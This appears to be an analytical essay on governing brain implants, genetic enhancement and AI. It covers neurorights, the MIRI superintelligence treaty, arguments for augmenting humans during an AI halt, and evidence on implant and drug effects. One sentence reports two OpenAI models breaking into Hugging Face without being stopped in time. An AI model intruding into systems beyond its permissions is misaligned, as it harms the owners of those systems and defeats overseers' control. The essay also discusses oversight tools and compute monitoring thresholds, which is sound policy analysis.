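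Other critics think new rights are premature. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, held a round table with the OECD in November 2021, and it concluded that specific neurorights might matter in future but that it could be too early to develop them. Others object that new rights duplicate existing law. Radu notes that the Council of Europe and UNESCO's bioethics committee each decided independently that governments should adapt existing rights instead of creating new ones. Bublitz and colleagues show that the main UN covenants already protect privacy and health, including mental health, while the European Charter of Fundamental Rights and the American Convention on Human Rights protect mental integrity.

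The Neurorights Foundation, which lobbies for these protections at the UN, replies that international law has critical gaps. Andrew (2025) identifies two in *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance*. Privacy law relies heavily on consent, but many neural signals are involuntary, so a person who agrees to share them cannot control what they reveal. It is also unclear whether the law should treat brain signals as medical information, biometric data or a category of their own.

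These are good reasons for clearer rules on brain data, but weaker ones for new constitutional rights, because ordinary legislation can protect this data. Colorado, for example, added neural data to its existing privacy act in 2024.

Some lists of proposed neurorights include a right to fair access to mental augmentation, so that its benefits do not go only to the rich. If a court took that right seriously, a government that restricted enhancement might have to justify the restriction to citizens who wanted it. The same concern for the person can therefore support wider access in one country and a therapy-only rule in another.

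### Prohibitions that do not depend on AI

A stricter branch of this camp would forbid some enhancement even if AI posed no danger. Bublitz and colleagues propose a moratorium on selling any non-medical implant until regulators have a working "Mental Impact Assessment", a test for harmful effects on thought and feeling under realistic conditions. Clinical trials can miss such effects because a consumer might use a device far more often than a patient would, with no doctor watching. Researchers would study users' behaviour and interview them closely about their experience, then continue to monitor the device once it was on sale. The group wants an outright ban for children.

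They cite the smartphone as a warning, because billions of people adopted it before anyone had good evidence about its effects on attention. They also identify a gap in current law. In 2022 the EU put non-medical brain stimulators worn outside the body in its highest risk class for medical devices, but it put off deciding how to classify implants. They know of no country with special rules for non-medical devices that only read the brain.

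The proposal has drawbacks. The EU's restrictions also applied to research equipment, which angered neuroscientists, and the group admits that some past moratoria failed or held back useful work. It accepts that risk because it sees no pressing social need for implants in healthy people. Much of the case for the moratorium depends on this premise, which anyone who thinks humanity needs smarter people to cope with AI will reject.

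The most ambitious plan for governing inherited changes is a treaty that the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi drafted in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002). Countries would have to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one carrying deliberate inheritable changes, and to oversee their fertility clinics. The lawyers feared that altered and unaltered humans might come to see each other as threats, which could lead to genocide, and they compared species-altering experiments to weapons of mass destruction. The strictest proposal in this tradition therefore rests largely on a security argument, and on the interests of humanity as a whole more than those of any patient.

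No such treaty exists. UN talks on cloning ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration, after states that wanted to ban all human cloning failed to agree with those that wanted to ban only the birth of cloned children.

Europe does have a binding rule in Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. It therefore rules out editing for enhancement even when the change would not be inherited. But the convention binds only the countries that have ratified it, and Britain, Germany, the United States and China have not.

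Article 13 also does not cover embryo selection, which changes no DNA. The next article forbids parents to use fertility treatment to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious hereditary disease linked to sex, but the drafters wrote no similar rule for predicted intelligence. A clinic that ranked embryos by expected IQ might break national law without breaching either article.

In a more recent proposal, from May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. It would not cover the gene therapies that their members develop, which treat a patient without affecting descendants. The call has no legal force, and as of December 2026 more than eight years of the proposed period remain. Much of the case for the moratorium concerns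 safety, so a reliable editing technique would remove a large part of the justification, and supporters of a permanent ban on enhancement would need a different argument.

Countries enforce the prohibition on germline editing mostly through national law. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. In the United States, a clause that Congress first attached to the FDA's budget in 2015 stopped the agency from considering applications to begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Bublitz and colleagues cite germline editing as a prohibition that has won wide acceptance and guided research. But the prohibition succeeded when editing an embryo offered no obvious military or economic advantage, so it is limited evidence of how well a ban would hold if editing could produce strong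 augmentation.

### What individual rights leave out

Even in civilian life, protecting people one at a time can miss problems that arise from the wider system. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argued this in September 2026 in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. It asks regulators to look at whole systems of devices, data, models and cloud services that learn from many users and adapt to influence them. According to Bublitz and colleagues, Synchron, which makes the implant that surgeons insert through a vein, already presents its BCIs as a means of "population-level neural data collection" for training AI. Even if every user consented, they could help to build a model that is good at steering people who never consented. The group concedes that many of these abilities remain unevenly developed. If it is right about where they are heading,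 some of the most important harms will arise where separate regimes would divide responsibility.

Rivalry between states is the more serious omission. UNIDIR finds that governance efforts have largely failed to consider military use. The academic literature has a similar gap. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies* is a 2025 review of dozens of articles. Its discussion of developers' social responsibility cites five that would discourage research on enhancement and other uses outside healthcare, but only two that raise military dual use.

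Suppose a country offered implants to its intelligence analysts, obtained proper consent, protected their data and removed the devices on request. It could satisfy nearly every standard described above. A rival would see only that the analysts had become better at their jobs, and none of these instruments would entitle it to inspect the programme or demand limits. The rival might start its own programme with less care over consent, which would begin the "enhancement race" that UNIDIR fears. Bublitz and colleagues expect similar pressure among employees and compare it to doping in sport.

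Consent is a poor safeguard for soldiers. UNESCO's workplace standard assumes that employees can opt out, but soldiers work under orders and may lose their careers if they refuse an implant. The proposed moratorium would not protect them either, because it forbids placing devices on the market, and an army could commission devices for its own use without doing so.

The group recognises the problem, describing neurotechnology as part of a global technological arms race. It thinks a common position would make countries more willing to accept limits. It finds some encouragement in China's 2024 ethics guidelines, which permit research on augmenting healthy people but call for moderation and strict regulation. However, American rules are more liberal, and guidelines for researchers do not commit a country's army to the same limits.

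Person-centred rules still have some value for security. A state that could compel citizens to accept implants, or parents to select embryos, could augment its population faster than one that had to wait for volunteers. A well-enforced ban on coercion would remove that advantage. But the governments most tempted to use compulsion are the least likely to follow a recommendation that nobody can enforce.

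Even so, augmentation does not have to share a treaty with AI, because weapons negotiators could address military BCIs separately. The urgency of doing so depends on whether states are competing to augment their people.

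## The case for restricting AI while speeding up human augmentation

Unlike Bublitz and colleagues, a third camp sees a pressing need to enhance healthy people. Its best-known members are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They want governments to halt frontier AI development and scientists to make some people much smarter before it resumes.

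### A halt and a way out of it

The argument starts from the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals people want it to. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, compares the field to alchemy, whose practitioners often believed they were close to turning lead into gold. The alchemists' mistakes did not endanger the species, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

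Supporters of this approach doubt that AI could work out how to make superintelligence safe. They argue that an AI able to do what the best researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and that those researchers would be unable to check its answer. They would rather rely on people because humans come "pre-aligned", meaning that the smartest share the basic social motives of everyone else. Someone one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. A large number of such people, with years or decades to work, might design a safe superintelligence.

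The halt to AI development has to come before augmentation. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect augmented researchers to win a race against AI companies, and even supporters of augmentation expect to wait decades for augmented adults. Yudkowsky and Soares describe augmentation as uncertain, and as the most promising of several ways to use the time a halt would provide.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, has been more specific about how smart these people would need to be. He worked on alignment for about a decade, much of it at MIRI, and now promotes human intelligence amplification. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally. Probably nobody ever has, and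 no test can measure it. Even strong augmentation would leave an average person far short of it, so the plan requires either much larger gains or people who would have been exceptional anyway.

On this view, joint governance would be a serious mistake. If a treaty restrained AI and augmentation equally, people would be no more capable at the end of the halt than at the start, and so no better prepared when someone eventually broke or lifted it. Benson-Tilsen writes in *New cause area* (2026), "But in the long run, you still need an out!"

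The argument depends heavily on its bleak starting view of alignment, which many AI researchers reject. Anyone who thinks today's researchers can make AI safe step by step has little reason to wait for smarter researchers. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for the legal publication Lawfare under the title *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI has drafted a treaty for the first half of the strategy, restricting AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and monitor those above 10²². Owners of AI chip clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth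 in 2025) would have to keep them in declared facilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles intended mainly to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

Neither the proposal's main text nor its draft articles on training, chips and research mention human augmentation. They define superintelligence as a kind of AI, and AI as a computational system, so an augmented person falls outside the definition. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for ending the halt, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement among experts on the methods, but they don't list smarter researchers as a condition.

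The software that augmentation needs would mostly be allowed too, because the draft encourages narrow AI for purposes such as medicine. That should cover programs that decode brain signals, and probably those that predict traits from DNA. Connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, may be an exception, because the notes to the draft list it as a field the coalition might restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A detailed wiring map could also help engineers design better implants, so a halt on AI might unintentionally slow one route to augmentation.

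Leaving augmentation out of the treaty makes political sense. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, people who want to ban augmentation and people who want to subsidise it can support the same halt on AI and argue about augmentation afterwards. But the treaty would then deliver only half of the strategy. The other half, speeding up augmentation, currently relies on donors and enthusiasts. Benson-Tilsen's *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), for example, invited scientists to seek funding for work on topics from chromosome engineering to ethics and policy.

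### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen explained why he thinks augmentation would help in a November 2025 essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk for existential risk, here the risk that AI destroys humanity. One of his arguments borrows a test from Bostrom and fellow philosopher Toby Ord.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord suggested that many people oppose cognitive enhancement out of status quo bias, a preference for the way things are merely because they are that way. They proposed that anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise some quantity should ask whether it would be good to lower it. A person who rejects both changes is claiming that the present level is at or near the best, and ought to explain why.

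Benson-Tilsen applies the test by arguing that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk, though he acknowledges that this is not a proof.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because a less intelligent humanity would presumably build superintelligence later, if at all, and a person who wants to halt AI might well count that as an improvement. The conclusion also goes further than the test supports. Strong augmentation is a large change, and even if risk falls when intelligence rises slightly, it may increase again at higher levels.

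Bostrom and Ord accepted that a good explanation could meet the test, for instance if society had adapted to the present level or if the transition itself would have drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen himself offers such an explanation in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a list of reasons why augmentation might increase the risk. One is that institutions have adapted to people's current abilities, so a rapid rise could leave regulators unable to keep up. He considers many of the reasons false or misleading as presented, though some give him "real pause".

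A second version of the test addresses the disruption that change can cause. Suppose a pollutant is about to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors prevent the loss with a permanent therapy. When the pollutant disappears years later, the therapy leaves everyone smarter than they were at the start. Few people would damage their brains to return to the old level, so anyone who would keep this gain needs a reason to refuse the same gain when doctors offer it directly. The example works well for a modest gain that everyone shares, but it is much less helpful for judging a gain of 50 IQ points for a few thousand children.

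### Abundance and the single attempt

Benson-Tilsen argues that abundance would weaken the motive for building very powerful AI. People want such AI largely because they expect it to cure diseases, extend life and make everyone richer. If millions of brilliant people were already doing these things, companies would have less reason to gamble on superintelligence and would find the gamble harder to justify to the public. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties. He points to centuries of improvement in health, leisure and liberty as evidence that societies tend to behave better when they have more to spare.

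The historical trend is real, but it does not show that wealth makes societies cautious about AI. The United States is among the richest countries in history and leads the race to build it. Abundance would also do little to reduce the military motive, since a government would still fear a rival's AI even if its own country's medical care improved. The argument is more plausible during a halt in AI development, when governments under constant pressure to resume could point to another source of medical progress.

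Benson-Tilsen argues that extra brainpower helps good projects more than bad ones because helping is harder than harming. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, someone trying to build powerful AI by any means can fail repeatedly and learn from each failure. Someone trying to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, because the first serious failure could kill everyone, so they have to understand the problem in advance instead of relying on trial and error.

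That conclusion holds only if smarter people work on the good projects. Greater intelligence would also help someone who needs just one idea to make a dangerous technology cheap. Not everyone agrees that alignment allows only one attempt, since researchers can learn from the failures of weaker AI systems. Until a superintelligence exists, nobody can test whether those lessons would apply to it.

### Red and Blue research

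In part 2, Benson-Tilsen places research that makes AI more capable on a spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research takes ideas that already work and applies them on a huge scale. It needs large data centres, whose chips, electricity use and heat governments can detect. Blue research is the search for new theoretical ideas, which people can often carry out with discussion and ordinary computers. Red research is more likely to cause a sudden leap in the near future, but Blue research does more to bring superintelligence closer in the long run. Blue research is also much harder to find or even define.

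Intelligence helps most where progress depends on a difficult idea, so augmented people would speed up Blue research more directly than Red. This could undermine an agreement that relies on counting chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, too few to trigger monitoring. If augmented researchers doubled the pace of improvement, cutting the requirement to a ninth each year, the same drop would take about two years.

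Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training for this reason. Inspectors would interview scientists, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They consider this feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Successful augmentation would enlarge that group, and some of its new members might be very good at hiding their work. Inspectors might then want to track people because they are augmented, which would conflict with the rights the second camp wants to protect.

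Augmentation could indirectly benefit AI capabilities research, because the field offers money and status and AI companies would probably recruit many of the augmented people. Benson-Tilsen adds that extra talent may help alignment research less than capabilities research. Many capabilities researchers can work in parallel, testing ideas and combining the ones that work. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments to run and must understand many constraints before they can contribute. A large number of fairly smart people would therefore help capabilities research more than alignment, which would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary people.

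This creates a problem for the strategy, because Benson-Tilsen assumes that augmentation would be open to everyone. He thinks allowing only people of good character to be augmented would be impractical and ethically fraught. But open access is likely to produce many moderately augmented people as well as the few extraordinary ones, and by his own account the larger group would mostly speed up AI.

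His best reply is that smarter people would be better at seeing the danger. He argues that most leaders of AI research do not want to kill everyone and might stop if they understood the risk better. Others would also find it harder to dismiss warnings against superintelligence if they came from large numbers of obviously brilliant people. He concedes that very smart people can still deceive themselves when their salaries depend on it.

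The evidence so far is discouraging. One reader of part 2 observed that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI, which suggests that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. Benson-Tilsen replied that augmentation would probably still be valuable, but that the point was also a reason to improve other traits, perhaps through better parenting. Today's gifted people are an imperfect guide to a generation that grew up during a halt, when AI companies might not be hiring. No one knows how that generation would split between safe and dangerous work, and the split could determine whether augmentation does more good than harm.

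### Intelligence without wisdom

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a broader case against relying on intelligence in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008). They argued that scientific progress puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of ever smaller groups, and that cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. Even if nearly everyone behaved well, a few malicious people could cause a catastrophe. They concluded that faster progress would increase this danger until people found and applied effective moral enhancement, which means strengthening dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice.

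Persson and Savulescu and Benson-Tilsen all start from the fact that harming is easier than helping, but they draw opposite conclusions. Benson-Tilsen thinks doing good needs the extra intelligence more because it is harder, while Persson and Savulescu think extra intelligence lets more people cause terrible harm. Which effect is larger probably depends on the technology. One skilled and malicious person may be enough to engineer a virus, whereas good defences need many people to cooperate, and intelligence alone does not produce cooperation.

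Benson-Tilsen's list includes a similar worry. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength and self-control might do little damage, but one who gained only the strength would be a disaster. He defines intelligence to include wisdom and good judgement, but admits that in practice it means IQ, because IQ is fairly easy to measure and traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase. A clinic that selected embryos for test scores would therefore be selecting for whatever the tests measure, which may not include wisdom or good judgement.

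He replies that wisdom and judgement are difficult cognitive tasks, and that good values rest partly on understanding. The bioethicist John Harris gave Persson and Savulescu a related answer in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), arguing that reasoning and education are better routes to moral improvement than biological changes that might make people less free. Both replies have some force, because many harmful beliefs depend on factual mistakes, but a clever person can have cruel aims without making any. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion about AI. He helped found MIRI in 2000 to speed up smarter-than-human AI because he believed that greater intelligence brought greater morality, and later decided that he had been completely wrong.

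Another response is to offer cognitive and moral enhancement together. In the discussion under *New cause area*, Riccardo Zucco imagined a charity that would pay for cognitive enhancement only if the recipient also accepted moral enhancement. He recognised that somebody would have to define moral improvement, and that the scheme might be paternalistic. It would also need a reliable moral enhancement, and none exists. If intelligence becomes easier to raise than kindness, requiring both would in practice ban augmentation.

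### Are augmented people safer than AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that moderately augmented people would pose no great alignment problem of their own, because they would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. The AI blogger Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, reaches the opposite conclusion. People have selfish drives for power and status, some of them scheme, and success often corrupts them. Beren also argues that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person:

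| What overseers need to do | With an AI model | With an augmented person |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor thoughts | Read its written reasoning and probe its internal activity | Use crude brain scans that the person will notice |
| Correct a fault | Retrain it, edit it or return to an earlier saved version | No way to restore an earlier state |
| Control what it learns | Choose its training data and test it in simulations | Children find their own information and may reject what they learn |
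| Run experiments | Train many versions quickly | Wait about 20 years for each generation |
| Repeat a success | Make exact copies | Every person develops differently |

The comparison is fair about control, but it leaves out motives. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI starts with alien motives, so developers need all these tools and may still fail, and that a kind person needs much less supervision. The tools also help only when developers use them in time. OpenAI could in principle have paused or retrained the two models that broke into Hugging Face, but it did not stop them in time.

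Beren replies that human values are mostly cultural, so an AI could learn them from language much as a child does. In that case, people would have no head start over AI. This is one of the deepest disagreements between the two sides, and neither has decisive evidence. An AI may describe human values accurately without acting on them, as some people do.

The two sides also imagine different programmes. Beren describes laboratories that turn ordinary cells into eggs and sperm, select or edit embryos, and grow them in artificial wombs. At roughly $100,000 a child, a trillion dollars a year would produce ten million people annually, some perhaps with IQs of 300 or more. Society would soon depend on their decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares want a far smaller increase in intelligence, introduced slowly, among people who are already visibly altruistic.

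There is some historical evidence about the smaller programme, since a few people of von Neumann's ability have lived and none of them seized power. But von Neumann helped design the atomic bomb and, according to people who knew him, favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. Having human motives and a brain of ordinary structure did not make his judgement safe. There is no evidence about people far beyond his ability, because the genetic studies that would guide their creation include nobody like them.

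Beren's comparison leaves out the safeguard that biology provides. A person cannot make a million copies of themselves overnight, and needs food, sleep and other people's cooperation. As Beren acknowledges, everyone else would also have 10 to 20 years of warning after the first group was born. An augmented person with bad intentions would be dangerous in the way a gifted dictator is, and societies have some experience with dictators. A modest augmentation programme therefore looks safer than an uncontrolled superintelligence, though it could still be less safe than leaving both technologies alone.

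### A small augmented group

In part 2, Benson-Tilsen considers what might happen if the first augmented people formed a close community. They might share the same mistakes and correct one another less, while outsiders trusted them too much. They could persuade the public to let them build superintelligence before they were ready. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people may reasonably worry about a power grab. They propose choosing altruistic people, raising their abilities slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution.

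That answer relies on institutions that nobody has designed, and on someone having the authority to decide who counts as altruistic. It is also hard to apply to genetic methods, because nobody can check the character of an embryo. Supporters could select parents or teachers instead, but the children would have to be free to choose other work. A programme that raised them for one task would treat them as tools, which the second camp would rightly oppose.

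Wide access is a better reply. Benson-Tilsen argues that if everyone can use a technology, the majority is better able to restrain those who would misuse it. He wants augmentation to be cheap and legal, and to appear first in a diverse liberal democracy. In a comment on *New cause area*, titotal objected that inventors do not decide how others use their technology. If one country adopted augmentation and its neighbour banned it, the first might come to regard the second as inferior, and such beliefs have led to harm before. Benson-Tilsen expects augmented children to be too varied, and to overlap too much with everyone else, to form a distinct class. That is probably true if small gains are spread across a population, but much less likely for the first few thousand strongly augmented people, on whom the whole strategy depends.

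Governments could use subsidies and licensing to influence who gets access to human augmentation. They would have to act early, because an expensive new procedure goes first to people who can pay or people the state selects.

### If the halt never comes

As of December 2026, governments have not agreed to halt AI, but anyone can fund augmentation research. The most likely result is therefore that augmentation goes ahead without a halt, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not recommend as a way to survive.

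In that situation, several of the objections become stronger. If augmentation sped up alignment and capabilities equally, alignment would still come after capabilities, and both would come sooner. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that a government might rush its AI programme because a rival was augmenting its people and not sharing the method. Augmentation would then add to the pressure the halt was supposed to remove.

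Benson-Tilsen still favours starting now. He thinks it is unreasonable to be more than 80 per cent confident that very powerful AI will arrive within 15 years, and estimates that having augmented people in 40 years instead of 50 could reduce existential risk by about a percentage point. That estimate depends on guesses about when AI will arrive and whether augmented people would help. If the second guess is wrong, speeding up augmentation could increase the risk.

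The halt is also becoming harder to design. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. They warned that once models could do so, an agreement would also have to control how people used existing AI, which would require more intrusive inspection. Models have improved considerably since then. If they can already supply many of the ideas that Blue research needs, augmented people would add less to the danger, but a halt long enough for those people to grow up would be harder to enforce.

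## How much each technology adds to human ability

The plan to speed up augmentation and the proposals to restrain it both assume that its effects will be large. If an implant makes an intelligence analyst 5 per cent faster, a rival state loses little by ignoring it, and no government would let foreign inspectors into its hospitals to prevent such a small gain. A gain equivalent to 40 IQ points would change both decisions. So far, researchers have measured large gains only in patients who could barely communicate beforehand, while the gains in healthy people are small or doubtful.

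### What implants do for patients

Cursor control has come closest to normal performance. Neuralink, the implant company Elon Musk co-founded, had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The company measures their cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. It says able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10 bits per second and that several participants have scored higher. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week.

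Scores like these usually come from a game in which the player clicks on whichever square of a grid lights up. On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, each correct click is worth about 10 bits, so a score of 10 means roughly one correct click a second. That is a remarkable recovery for someone who cannot move a hand, but a healthy person can already do about as well with a mouse.

Devices worn outside the skull are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for a headband and 4.8 to 6.4 for a mouse. The mouse scored lower here than in Neuralink's figures because the tests differ, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing devices within the same test. Compared that way, Neuralink's best users match a mouse, while the headband is less than a tenth as fast as one.

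People who use implants to produce text are still slower than healthy people. In the systems below, the user tries to write, speak or type with muscles that no longer respond properly, and software decodes the attempt. The technology blog Live in the Future lists the implant results, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the speeds for healthy people.

| Method | Speed | Errors |
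|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted handwriting (2021) | 18 words a minute | 5.9% of characters |
| Implant, attempted speech (2023) | 62 words a minute | 23.8% of words |
| Implant, attempted typing (2026) | 22 words a minute | No wrong words in 81% of test blocks |
| Healthy expert typist | 120 words a minute | – |
| Healthy speaker at a comfortable pace | 160 words a minute | – |

Speed trades off against accuracy. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported a speech implant that got 97.5 per cent of words right, but at about 32 words a minute. Its user was a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body.

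Attempting to speak is tiring for people with paralysis, so Kunz, Krasa and colleagues tested whether a brain-computer interface could decode imagined words instead, in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025). They recorded from the motor cortex of four people, three with ALS and one who had had a stroke. Three of the four imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned the signals into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of words wrong. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, it got 26 to 54 per cent wrong.

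Those participants were silently saying sentences the researchers had given them. When the researchers asked people to think freely, for instance about a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. A healthy person could convey thoughts to a computer more effectively by speaking.

### Ten bits per second

Musk wants healthy people to have implants because he thinks fingers are too slow. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said in 2018, arguing that a faster link would let people work in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister believe the brain itself is the bottleneck. They estimated how much information people act on each second in a wide range of tasks, counting only differences that change the result. For typing, they counted which key a person hit but not how hard.

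An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist conveys 10 bits per second. Speech at 160 words a minute conveys 13 bits per second.

People absorb information at about the same rate when they don't have to move. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors memorise a Rubik's cube before solving it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means absorbing 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions learning binary digits or the order of a pack of cards managed between 5 and 18 bits per second. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit more than a billion bits per second, so nearly everything the senses pick up has no effect on what a person does. Zheng and Meister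 predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why adding electrodes need not help. Even if a device records a huge amount of neural activity and software recognises many distinct states in it, the user still has to decide what to say and confirm that the output is right. More electrodes reduce errors and save effort, but they do much less to speed up deciding. If a decoder picks up a word that the user considered and rejected, the user has to delete it.

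Jiang is also sceptical about loading physical skills into the brain. A pianist's skill depends on the size of their hands, the strength of their muscles and years of correcting their own mistakes by ear. Copying the activity of a pianist's cortex into another person would not work unless that person's body matched the pianist's. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

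Even Paradromics, a company that makes implants, accepts much of this. It calculates that describing a person's posture, using 14 groups of joints with ten positions each and ten updates a second, takes about 465 bits per second. If Zheng and Meister are right, the body could express far more information than the mind supplies. Paradromics also advertises a device that carries more than 200 bits per second, but that is the hardware's capacity, and nobody has communicated at anywhere near that speed.

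The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's own table lists 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech in a comparison of 17 languages. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at the university, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

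These measurements all went through ordinary senses and muscles, so they could not have detected a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, if people have one. Jiang accepts that the speed of such a stream is an open question. Prediction software might raise the useful rate by finishing a sentence once the user has chosen the first few words. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the limit, but admitted that nobody really knows why it exists.

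Information rate is a poor measure of intelligence. A mathematician writing out a proof and someone typing a casual message may both produce 10 bits per second. The estimate of 10 bits per second is good evidence that a faster connection would not make people cleverer, but it has little bearing on an implant that would improve memory or reasoning inside the brain.

### Memory, drugs and stimulation

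No brain implant has added to the abilities of healthy people, and trials do not recruit them. The closest evidence comes from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues used a decoder to detect when a patient was about to fail to memorise a word, and stimulated the temporal cortex at that moment. Patients recalled about 15 per cent more words. In the same year Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, with patterns modelled on each patient's own brain activity during correct answers. They reported that memory improved by about 35 per cent.

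These results are the most interesting for anyone who hopes to enhance healthy people with implants. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have repaired a fault that a healthy brain does not have. Remembering more words from a list is also very different from reasoning better.

The evidence for wearable devices is weaker. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) report doubts about whether EEG headbands measure attention reliably. Pupils or workers who wear one might concentrate better only because they know someone is watching the readings. Even an accurate headband might not reveal whether the wearer was concentrating on a lesson or on a phone.

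Drugs are easier to test, and their effects are small. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate, prescribed for attention disorders under names such as Ritalin, improved test performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, the two gains would be about 3 and 2 points, but most of the trials measured narrower abilities than IQ, such as recall or sustained attention.

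These three drugs may not help at all with work that resembles a real job. In a study published in 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults the drugs and a placebo on different occasions, then asked them to pack a knapsack with the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Participants spent longer and made more moves on the drugs than on the placebo, but each move added less to the knapsack's value.

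Electrical stimulation through the scalp has a similarly mixed record. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed studies of single sessions of weak direct current and found no reliable effect on healthy adults' cognition. Repeated sessions may do more for older people. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues stimulated volunteers aged 65 to 88 with alternating current for 20 minutes a day on four days, and the volunteers' memory for word lists improved for at least a month. Memory tends to decline at that age, so the improvement may be closer to restoration than enhancement.

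### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection has no grown-up children to test yet, but simple arithmetic gives a reasonable forecast. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a genetic score predicts a share R² of the variance in IQ, the predicted part has a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Embryos from the same couple vary genetically by only half as much as the whole population, which reduces this to 15 × √(R²/2). Choosing the best of several embryos then gives an average gain of:

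gain = k × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here k is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. For ten embryos, k is about 1.54. If a score predicts 10 per cent of the variance, the square root of that share is 0.224, so the embryos' predicted scores have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points and the best of ten is about 5 points above the couple's average.

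Extra embryos add little, because k rises only to 1.87 with twenty embryos. Losses during IVF matter more, since the best embryo may not produce a baby. If each embryo had a 50% chance of producing one and the parents tried them in order from the highest ranked, the average gain would fall from 5 points to a little under 4.

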